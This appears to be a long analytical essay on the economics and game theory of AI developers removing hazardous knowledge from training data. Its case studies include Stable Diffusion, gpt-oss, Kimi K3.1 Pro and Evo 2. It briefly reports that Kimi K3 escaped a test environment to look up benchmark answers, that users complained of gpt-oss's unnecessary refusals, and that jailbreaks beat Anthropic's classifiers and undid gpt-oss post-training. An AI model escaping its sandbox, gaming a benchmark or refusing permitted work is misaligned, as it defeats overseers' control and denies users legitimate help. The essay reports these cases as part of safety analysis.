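Now the developer removes all biology. The assistant is worth $26 to the law firm, $27 to the software company and only $10 to the laboratory. The best price is $26, so the laboratory stops buying. Revenue falls by $38 to $52, although biology earned only $20 when sold alone. Some of the loss is what the laboratory used to pay for law and programming along with its biology.

A narrow removal costs the developer much less. Suppose it removes only the hazardous part of virology, which lowers the value of biology to the laboratory from $20 to $17 and doesn't affect the other two buyers. If the developer has to charge everyone the same price, it does best by cutting that price to $27, which brings in $81. If it can give the laboratory a private discount of $3, it keeps $87 of the original $90. The laboratory stays in both cases because the rest of the bundle is still worth having.

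Bundling explains why a maker of general assistants would resist removing a whole field, and also why customers might accept a small gap in an otherwise complete product. But the example has only one seller, and the laboratory might be less willing to accept the gap if another company offered the same bundle without it.

Real customers don't fit the theory perfectly. The gain from bundling shrinks when buyers' valuations of different subjects rise and fall together, as they would if some buyers wanted every subject and others wanted hardly any. Nobody has published willingness to pay by subject, but usage at least shows that buyers' needs vary. In a Pew survey reported by Good Morning America, 42 per cent of adult chatbot users used them to search for information, 38 per cent for work tasks, 24 per cent to make or edit images or videos and 20 per cent to seek medical advice. OpenAI's *How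 ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that six months after signing up, individual users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, out of 53 kinds. This measure somewhat overstates how much users branch out, because it counts every task a person has ever tried and so can never fall.

The assumption of nearly free copies also fits AI less well than newspapers, because an AI company pays for computing every time a customer asks something, and a newspaper has no such expense when a subscriber opens an article. But answers that mainly draw on knowledge are among the cheapest to produce. In the work conversations that Anthropic studied, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation. Covering one more rare subject therefore costs little when few people ask about it and the answers are short. The larger expense is running a model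 big enough to store knowledge about everything, which costs more on every request, including those that need no special knowledge.

### Specialist models against general ones

In a later paper, *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (2000), Bakos and Brynjolfsson argued that a large bundle can drive out a better product that covers only one thing, because a customer who already has the bundle will pay a specialist only for the improvement. Finance was an early test of whether this applied to language models.

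In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. It was trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text, which covered many other subjects. Later that year Xianzhi Li, Samuel Chan and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan compared it with OpenAI's general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required reasoning over company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent without any special training in finance, while BloombergGPT had scored about 43. Purpose-trained models still did better at some narrower tasks, such as identifying organisations' names in financial documents.

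OpenAI had almost certainly spent much more on GPT-4, so the comparison wasn't a fair test of specialisation. That hardly matters to a buyer, because a specialist model has to beat whatever general model is on sale. The makers of general models can also spread their costs over far more customers.

The same thing happened in law. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, had worked with OpenAI on a custom model trained on American case law. In May 2025 Harvey wrote that seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, beat its original system on its own test of legal work, and it began offering models from Anthropic and Google. Google launched MedLM, a family of medical models, in December 2023 and discontinued it in September 2025. It still publishes MedGemma, an open-weight medical model, but built it by giving a general model additional medical training.

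Specialist products have done much better than specialist models. Harvey kept growing after it stopped relying on its own model. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from medical research and has licensed material from journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, raised money in January 2026 at a valuation of $12 billion. Doctors choose it for its sources and its fit with clinical work, and there is no sign that they value it for lacking knowledge outside medicine. OpenAI introduced a health service inside ChatGPT the same month, which suggests that the makers of general assistants want to compete in medicine too. A developer whose model lacked knowledge of biology would enter that market at a disadvantage.

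Specialist companies can therefore hold a market, but usually by adding private documents, profession-specific software and customer support to a general model. Their success is weak evidence for a knowledge-limited model, since most of their products use models with no subjects removed. It does show that a company can earn well from a single field, so a developer building a restricted model for lawyers or accountants would at least know that paying customers exist.

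### Small models that look things up

The better commercial case for ignorance is that storing facts uses up a model's capacity. In June 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". It would run all the time on an ordinary computer and make heavy use of tools. His example was a model that doesn't know when William the Conqueror's reign ended but vaguely recognises the name and can look up the date. Later that year he also suggested that memorised knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on it when they should reason.

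Microsoft gave up some factual knowledge for better reasoning in its Phi-3 models, released in 2024. It trained them on heavily filtered web pages and text written by other models, both chosen to teach reasoning. To save space for reasoning, the developers left out material such as the results of particular football matches. They acknowledged that the smallest model couldn't store many facts and did poorly on trivia, and they suggested pairing it with a search engine. No one seems to have complained that the match results were missing.

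Peter Belcak, Greg Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia made the economic argument for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, calling a language model at each one. Most of these calls are for routine work, such as reading a command, filling in a form or summarising a page. Belcak and colleagues estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. For three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could handle between 40 and 70 per cent of the calls. Those percentages rest on the researchers' own judgments about which calls were simple enough, made in a paper written to persuade. They expected agents to keep calling a large model for conversation and open-ended reasoning.

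If they are right, a large part of the market will run on models that know comparatively little, and buyers will welcome the lower cost. That would remove the objection that nobody would accept a knowledge-limited model, since people readily accept gaps in an assistant's memory when the product still gives them the answer.

A model meant to withhold hazardous virology must fail to give the answer, but Karpathy's core would look it up as readily as it looked up William the Conqueror. Its makers would also want it to be even better than EleutherAI's filtered models at using a paper supplied in the prompt. Small size also removes knowledge indiscriminately. The developer saves money by letting the model lose whatever is rare or hard to compress, and has no reason to check whether that includes a recipe for a toxin.

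Still, storing facts outside the model could help a developer who wanted to restrict knowledge for safety. If customers came to expect this design, a company could leave some material out of the external database, or give only certain users access to it, without degrading the model for everyone else. The company would have to control the database, though. If the core model has open weights and an ordinary web connection, the user chooses what it retrieves.

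### Adobe Firefly and ignorance that protects the buyer

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, has openly advertised what it left out of its models' training data. It launched the image generator Firefly in March 2023 and promoted it as safe for commercial use, saying it had trained the model on pictures from its own Adobe Stock library, openly licensed work and material whose copyright had expired. Competing generators had been trained on pictures gathered across the web, and artists and photo agencies were suing some of their makers. Adobe offered business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims over Firefly's images.

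The restriction was looser than Adobe's advertising suggested. In April 2024 Bloomberg News reported that about 5 per cent of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, a competitor that had not limited itself to licensed pictures. The images came from Adobe Stock, which accepted AI-generated work from contributors. A company that promises its model was not trained on certain material has to know where all its training data came from, and Adobe had trouble with this even though it owned the library.

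Firefly nonetheless sold, and by April 2025 Adobe counted more than 22 billion images and other items made with it. That doesn't prove customers wanted the restriction, because Adobe had put Firefly inside Photoshop and other programs designers already paid for. But large companies have reason to care about copyright claims, and the indemnity gave them protection that an unrestricted model of equal quality would not.

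In the same month, Adobe added other companies' models to the Firefly app, including image generators from OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs. It presented them as a way to explore different styles and continued to offer its own models as the commercially safe choice. It later added more partners. Adobe evidently judged that customers wanted more than models trained on its licensed data could provide, and that it was better to sell the alternatives than to lose those customers.

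Leaving the choice to buyers works tolerably well when the concern is copyright. An advertising agency may be sued over the images it uses, so it has its own reason to choose a restricted image generator for a finished campaign, even when a less restricted one is easily available. Paying to reduce pollution mostly benefits other people, whereas the customer who pays for a restricted model gets the benefit of the restriction.

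Removing hazardous virology from a model mostly protects people other than its buyers. An honest laboratory gains almost nothing from its assistant lacking that knowledge. Adobe could sell both kinds of model side by side and still give cautious customers what they wanted. If a developer sold models both with and without hazardous virology, a person planning an attack would simply choose the one with it, and the developer would have paid for the removal and lost nearly all of the protection.

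## Which developers have removed knowledge on purpose, and did they keep it out?

Adobe limited Firefly's training data mainly to protect its customers from lawsuits. A few other developers have removed material to protect people who may never use the product. The first did so with an image generator in 2022, and the most recent did so with a Chinese language model in October 2026.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and sexual images

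Stability AI, a London company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned images on the web, and some of the training pictures were pornographic. The software included a checker that blanked out sexual pictures, but anyone running the software on their own computer could switch the checker off with a small code change.

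For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI filtered the training pictures. A LAION classifier estimated the probability that each picture was sexually explicit, and according to the model card, Stability AI kept only those scoring below 0.1. The filter therefore discarded many pictures that were probably innocent, because even a 10% chance of being explicit was enough to exclude a picture.

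Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, told users that an open model could not include both children and sexual content. An image generator can combine things that appear only separately in its training data, so a model trained on both can produce images of child sexual abuse even if its training data contained none. Removing children would have made the product worse for far more customers, so sexual images were the obvious thing to remove.

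Many users were angry about losing nudity, celebrity likenesses and the ability to imitate particular artists, James Vincent of The Verge reported in *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder and users are mad* (2022). The filter explains only some of these losses. Stability AI had also replaced the component that interprets the user's prompt, and the new one had learned much less about artists and celebrities. Mostaque said the company had not removed artists from the training pictures.

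The filter had removed so many ordinary photographs of people that version 2.0 was worse at drawing people. Stability AI acknowledged this when it released version 2.1 on 7 December, two weeks after 2.0. It had raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, so the new filter removed only pictures that the classifier was almost certain were explicit. The company trained the basic 2.0 model for another 220,000 steps with the looser filter rather than starting again. That was about 16 per cent of the 1.4 million steps the model had already had.

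Some people kept using version 1.5 after version 2.1 came out. Stability AI's partner Runway had published 1.5 in October 2022. It was still freely available, and nobody could withdraw the copies already downloaded. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that 1.5 remained the most popular model for making explicit images. He had also found more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse through the LAION-5B index, and he recommended that websites stop distributing versions of 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Runway took down its copy in August 2024, but other people had already posted theirs.

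Thiel's finding is about explicit images, so it can't show how many users stayed with version 1.5 for other purposes, or why. Even users who didn't object to the filter had good reasons not to switch, because 1.5 ran on cheaper hardware than the larger 2.0 models and hobbyists had already built thousands of add-ons for it.

Stability AI again removed sexually explicit images for Stable Diffusion 3, and the open-weights version it released in June 2024 became notorious for mangled bodies. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica reported that users were posting pictures of women lying on grass with their limbs in impossible places, and that many blamed the filter. Stability AI never confirmed that explanation, though it later conceded that the model had fallen short of its standards. It released an improved version, 3.5, in October.

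By then it had a strong competitor in Black Forest Labs, which several of Stable Diffusion's original researchers had founded. That company also reported removing several categories of sexual and other unsuitable material before training FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model that it released with open weights in 2025. People who want such images use versions that hobbyists have fine-tuned to produce them. So the practice of filtering survived the 2022 backlash and even spread to a rival, although within two weeks Stability AI reversed a threshold so strict that it damaged ordinary pictures of people.

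### OpenAI's gpt-oss models and hazardous biology

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to the model card, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model sold only as a hosted service. Reusing them probably made the removal very cheap. OpenAI also acknowledged that attackers can fine-tune open weights and that nobody can recall them.

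The model card does not give the amount of text removed or compare the models with unfiltered versions. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could, to test what an expert attacker could do with it. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating threats, and for hacking, they trained it on security contests. The resulting model was weaker than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The retrained gpt-oss-120b was slightly better at biology than the other open-weight models they tested.

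This is useful evidence about whether the release was safe, but it can't isolate the effect of the filter. The attacked model may have trailed o3 because it lacked certain biology knowledge, because it was smaller, or because its training differed in some other way. It also had a browser, which could have supplied some of the text that the filter removed.

Customers hardly discussed the missing biology. They praised the models' reasoning and low running costs, and complained about unnecessary refusals and poor general knowledge. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, the larger model gave false answers to 49 per cent of questions and the smaller one to 53 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar reasoning scores. OpenAI attributed this to smaller models knowing less about the world. In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*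 (2025), the software engineer Sean Goedecke guessed instead that OpenAI had relied heavily on text written by other models, as Microsoft had for its Phi series, partly because such text is safer. If he was right, OpenAI had restricted the models' knowledge well beyond biology, and users were noticing this when they complained about poor general knowledge.

Within about ten days, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell, had fine-tuned the smaller model on some 20,000 ordinary web documents to make it behave as though it had never had post-training. It then answered requests that the original refused. Such training teaches a model almost no virology, so it would leave a gap in the model's knowledge of biology roughly as it was. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying harmful content. It fine-tuned them from the gpt-oss models, so they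 started with the same gap.

### Anthropic's choice of classifiers

Anthropic filtered some of the training data for Claude Opus 4, a hosted model that it launched in May 2025, but has not published a comparison with an unfiltered version. The model could still help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In a trial described in its system card, participants who wrote such plans with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, but Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out a serious risk. It launched the model with classifiers that block dangerous requests about such weapons and with stronger protection against theft of the weights.

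Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, later explained why the company relies on classifiers instead of data filtering. Kyle O'Brien, lead author on EleutherAI's filtering study, was among those who replied asking for the evidence.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a Claude model with 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by other models. Without classifiers, 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent with them. With the classifiers, the service also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real users' requests and used 23.7 per cent more computing. A newer version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, added about 1 per cent to the computing and wrongly blocked about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

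That last figure is one request in 2,000, which is within the range estimated earlier for the share of conversations that removing hazardous virology would affect. A good classifier may therefore inconvenience about as many honest users as a narrow removal would. Its larger commercial advantage is that the company can adjust it after launch, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. If a data filter removes too much, the company may not find out until it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and it then has to train the model further to repair the damage.

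Classifiers can fail too. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and within a week four participants had got through all eight levels, one of them with a single jailbreak that worked at every level. Someone who stole the weights could also run the model without the classifiers. These weaknesses are the best argument for using both filtering and classifiers, especially since filtering takes so little computing.

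O'Brien's request for evidence is reasonable because the public results cover only one side of the comparison. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to report how much dangerous help a filtered model of commercial size still gives when a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, and how much worse filtering makes it at legitimate biology. Anthropic's published filtering experiment used small models and a fairly mild filter. It gives little support to the view that filtering harms useful abilities too much, though it could support the view that a mild filter achieves too little. Anthropic may have better evidence from its larger models, and it has a commercial reason to keep such details private.

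### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, removed material on hacking before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model in October 2026, it reported how well the model could hack with and without the removal, which is the most informative comparison published so far.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3, the company's model from July, with much more post-training. A large part of that was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot did this across hundreds of kinds of task at once.

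During this work Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

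It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It succeeded if, within three attempts, it made the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the program's normal defences on. The scores below are from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

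| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still solved well over twice as many as its predecessor. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, and the removal cancelled about a sixth of that:

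$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

K3 was about three months old. If progress from K3 to its successor had been constant over that time, the removal would have set Moonshot back by about two weeks. The last few tasks on a test are usually the hardest, so comparing the odds of success may be fairer, and that gives a setback closer to four weeks.

Even these estimates may be too precise. All four scores match a whole number of tasks solved out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). If the test had 21 tasks, the released model solved two fewer than the unfiltered one, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The released model would also have solved ten more than K3, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Outsiders can test the model that Moonshot released, but they would need the unfiltered one to measure the effect of the removal.

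### Why general progress outran the removal

Writing an exploit is mostly programming. The attacker reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it will break, writes a test, sees it fail and tries again. A model learns to do this by repairing ordinary software, and Moonshot kept that training because it is much of what customers pay for.

Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis suggest that K3.1 Pro improved mainly in this kind of persistence. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model completes programming jobs by typing commands and reading the results. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent on it, up from 13 per cent for K3. On Humanity's Last Exam, which relies much more on academic knowledge, the score rose only from 47 to 52 per cent, and on a set of physics research problems it rose from 23 to 25. Security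 scores also made large gains, from 58 to 95 per cent on one test and from 41 to 64 on another, although Moonshot had removed the security training.

The exploit test also gave models the source code and a hint, so they didn't have to remember much about a particular flaw. EleutherAI's filtered models similarly did well on biology once they had the right abstract in the prompt.

The removal also came late. K3 had already been pretrained on a huge body of text and could solve a third of the tasks before the new training began. Moonshot limited what the model would learn from then on but left most of what it already knew in place. K3.1 Pro is therefore only partly a knowledge-limited model, and its results are weak evidence of what a thorough filter at the start of pretraining would do. Such a filter would be harder to design for hacking than for virology. A developer can leave out papers on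 enhancing viruses and still teach a model to write business letters, but hackers and good programmers need much of the same knowledge about memory, networks and operating systems.

### A policy that moves with the frontier

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of keeping its open models from pushing forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a frontier that includes closed models. Moonshot never promised to make the model bad at hacking. Maier reports that the company ranks K3.1 Pro below some closed models that customers had already been using for at least three months. Moonshot wants these abilities to spread gradually, and it points out that open models also help defenders, such as a team checking software that nobody has reviewed for years.

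This has a clear weakness as a safety rule, because it sets no level of hacking ability that is too dangerous to publish. Whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases a stronger model, Moonshot can release a stronger one of its own a few months later and still comply. The delay has some value, since software companies can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before everyone has the same ability. Whether three months is long enough depends on how quickly people install the repairs, and owners of old, neglected software are likely to be the slowest.

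The rule also suits Moonshot commercially, because a company still catching up gives up very little by promising not to get ahead in one field. The removal left K3.1 Pro competitive in the programming work that Moonshot was promoting. The model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's leading models, on Moonshot's run of Terminal-Bench, and Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world for general ability. Moonshot sold access at half the price of Opus 5.5. Strong test results did not guarantee sales, though. Two days after the announcement, Lambert (2026) was asking in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* why a model with such good scores had met a mixed reaction and whether people would adopt it.

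Moonshot had other reasons to look careful. According to AsiaOne, a week before the announcement China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that discover software flaws. K3 had attracted scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. The stated reason may still have been sincere, but these events make it harder to treat the case as an example of what a company would do without outside pressure.

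Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then tried K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks used to measure how far an attacker can get. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

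These results are consistent with Moonshot's policy. Mythos 5 represented the frontier of closed models in June, and people could download an open model that matched it in November, about five months later. In July the institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it later judged that the gap had broadly held. Removing knowledge therefore didn't make Moonshot's model unusually weak for an open one. A person who downloaded it in November got better help with hacking than any open-weight model had offered in the summer.

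Experts disagree about how much harm this does. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends his earlier view that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked in April. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had in his view reached a similar level without obvious disaster in the month after its release. By the end of October, after a run of critical flaws in widely used software, he still largely held that view but said he was nervous about it. He also describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. Moonshot's removal prevented little harm whether or not Lambert is right, because there was little to prevent if defenders can mostly keep up, and the released model was still very capable if they can't.

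A test that NIST, the American standards agency, used in its evaluation of K3 could help show how much such a removal achieves. The test, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to taking full control of it. By running both its filtered and unfiltered models through such a test, a developer could see which stages the removal had made harder, and other developers could repeat the comparison.

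### Biological models without viruses

Developers of specialised biological models have gone further than the makers of general assistants, because they can leave out whole branches of life without much effect on most users. The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025. They trained it on the DNA of more than 100,000 organisms but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. As expected, the model performed poorly on those viruses. EvolutionaryScale, which sells protein models, released a small version of ESM3 with open weights in 2024, after removing viral proteins and certain toxins from its training data. It offered larger versions only through its own service.

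As far as the public record shows, neither developer put the missing data back, but other people can. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black, Moritz Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it improved even on related viruses that were not in the new data. A virologist who needs a better model can do the same, which makes the exclusion easier for honest users to accept but also less effective at preventing misuse.

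### Why open-weight developers do it more

The pattern across these cases follows from the break-even rule. The same filter prevents more harm in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because few other safeguards survive an open release. In a hosted model, the filter stops only what gets past the refusals and classifiers.

Removing knowledge also often costs a developer less when it gives the model away. OpenAI gave away the gpt-oss models, so it lost no subscription when a biologist found them unhelpful, and it could still sell that biologist ChatGPT. EvolutionaryScale still had its larger models to sell. Stability AI was in a weaker position because its open model had made it famous, and it loosened its filter within two weeks. Moonshot sells access to the model it gives away, and it chose a removal that spared the programming skills its customers wanted.

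OpenAI has handled hosted and open-weight models differently. In July 2025, three weeks before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it began treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted system, as having High capability in biology. It kept selling ChatGPT agent, using classifiers, monitoring and refusals as safeguards. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, it checked that even a skilled attacker could not bring them up to that level.

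Some hosted developers have also filtered their training data. OpenAI filtered material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the data for GPT-4o, a hosted model, and only later reused the filters. Anthropic filtered some of the data for Opus 4. Hosted developers have little reason to advertise gaps in their products, so there may be more such filtering than outsiders know about. Developers that publish their weights don't always remove knowledge, either. Stability AI published its first models with pornography still in the training set. But the hosted developers used filtering alongside other safeguards and did not depend on it. When Anthropic judged Opus 4 to be potentially dangerous, it put classifiers in front of the model and kept selling it. Moonshot gave up that option when it posted its weights on Hugging Face.

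## What does a rival's unrestricted model do to the incentive?

In the break-even example, the $100 million of sales lost by removing a subject was a fixed amount. In practice the loss depends on competitors, because a laboratory that finds a gap in its assistant's knowledge has little reason to cancel unless a competitor offers an assistant without the gap.

### A game with two companies

Two hypothetical companies of equal size sell similar assistants, and each is deciding whether to remove hazardous virology from its next model. Filtering would cost each company $20 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm done with its product. Each expects to pay for 5 per cent of such harm, so removal would save it $50 million. If only one company removes the subject, it loses $100 million of sales to the other. If both do, dissatisfied customers cannot switch to an unrestricted rival, and each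 company loses only $20 million of sales.

The table gives the results in millions of dollars, compared with neither company removing anything. The company's own result comes before its rival's.

| | Rival leaves the knowledge in | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company leaves the knowledge in** | 0, 0 | 100, −70 |
| **Company removes it** | −70, 100 | 10, 10 |

If the rival leaves the knowledge in, a company loses 70 by removing it. If the rival removes it, the company makes 100 by leaving it in and only 10 by removing it. Leaving the knowledge in is better either way, and the same holds for the rival, so both leave it in and make nothing, though each would make 10 if both removed it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

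A company with no competitors would remove the subject, because it would lose $20 million of sales and spend $20 million on filtering but save $50 million. It gains from removal if it expects to pay for more than 4 per cent of the damage. If it faces a rival with an unrestricted model, that threshold rises to 12 per cent. It must expect to pay for more than 14 per cent before removal is the better choice whatever the rival does.

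The table also assumes that people planning an attack don't switch products. If they all moved to the unrestricted assistant, its maker would pay for another $50 million of harm and gain $50 million instead of $100 million. That is still more than the $10 million it would gain by removing the knowledge. The careful company would still lose $70 million, and the public would be no safer, because the attackers would do the same harm with a different product.

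### When both companies would remove the knowledge

Real companies release new models several times a year, so they can respond to each other. Suppose each company removes the subject as long as the other does, and never again after a breach. A company that keeps to this earns 10 every year, while one that breaks it earns 100 in the first year and nothing afterwards. Let $\delta$ be the present value of a dollar received next year. Keeping to the arrangement pays when

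$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 100, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge 0.9$$

An established company might well value next year's dollar at 90 cents or more, but a start-up that may run out of money within two years probably wouldn't. The condition also assumes that each company notices a breach within a year. If noticing took two years, the threshold would rise to about 95 cents. A breach could easily go unnoticed for that long, because AI companies rarely disclose their training data in detail and a polite refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

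More competitors make such an agreement harder to keep. If five companies agreed to remove the subject and one broke the agreement, that company might take $100 million of sales from each of the other four. The threshold would then be 97.5 cents.

Customer loyalty, by contrast, weakens the incentive to keep the subject in. If a company that removed the subject alone lost $25 million of sales instead of $100 million, it would come out $5 million ahead, so one company would remove it even if the other didn't. Each would still prefer that the other remove it, because keeping the subject in while the rival removed it would bring in $25 million. If the loss were only $10 million, both would remove the subject without any agreement.

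A shared reputation encourages companies to remove a subject only when they face the decision repeatedly. Suppose a disaster involving one company's model also frightens customers away from the other, so that each gains an extra 50 when its rival removes the subject. This doesn't affect a one-off decision, because a company's own choice doesn't change whether it gets the 50. But when the decision is repeated, mutual removal is worth 60 a year to each company, and the threshold for keeping to the arrangement falls from 90 cents to 60.

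### Cooperation between AI companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, analysed this kind of game in general terms. They assumed that being early to market brings at least a moderate advantage and, as a deliberate worst case, that companies care only about profit. A company cooperates by keeping its spending on safety at an acceptable level. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability $p$, it should do the same when

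$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

Here $a$ is a company's payoff when both cooperate, $b$ when it alone cooperates, $c$ when it alone defects, and $d$ when both defect. From this they drew five conditions that favour cooperation: companies trust one another, gain a lot from mutual cooperation, lose a lot from mutual defection, lose little if they cooperate and a rival defects, and gain little from defecting against a rival that cooperates.

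With the invented figures, the inequality becomes $10p - 70(1-p) > 100p$, which is false for every value of $p$. More trust makes removal slightly less attractive, because a company gives up 70 by removing the knowledge if it is certain that its rival will leave it in, but 90 if it is certain that its rival will remove it. Trust helps only if the rival's future conduct depends on what the company does now. Askell and colleagues expected that it usually would, and said that one-off games probably make the problem look worse than it is. But they warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-off game, because the advantage from one breach might be too large for later retaliation to matter.

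The main weakness of the analysis, which the paper acknowledges, is that it treats all conduct as either cooperation or defection. A company can breach an agreement by accident, or the parties can disagree about what it required. An agreement to filter would be especially prone to such disputes, because two companies could set very different thresholds and both truthfully say that they had filtered out hazardous biology.

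### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of AI competition, in which safety slows a team down. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

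Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety slightly, a team raises its chance of winning at a rate of $1/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s \times e$ to it. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability $1/n$. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

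Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take full precautions if this formula gives a higher number. With two teams, full enmity ($e=1$) and $\mu=1$, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, rising to 80 per cent with five teams. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can increase the risk of disaster. When $\mu=2$ and two teams are fully hostile, there is no risk if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. In that last case, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to full safety, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. AI companies are probably closest to this case, because they publish benchmark scores and outsiders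 rank each new model within days.

The model fits the removal of knowledge only loosely. The market for assistants has no single finish line, and a company in second place still has customers. Filtering also hardly slows a developer down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A company whose assistant helped someone start an epidemic might pay for only a small part of the damage, so in this respect Armstrong's teams have more reason to be careful than real companies.

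Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, has worked with several co-authors on models that relax some of these assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected that the best performer in Armstrong's model wins for certain, although research always involves luck. In their version, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

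$$\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

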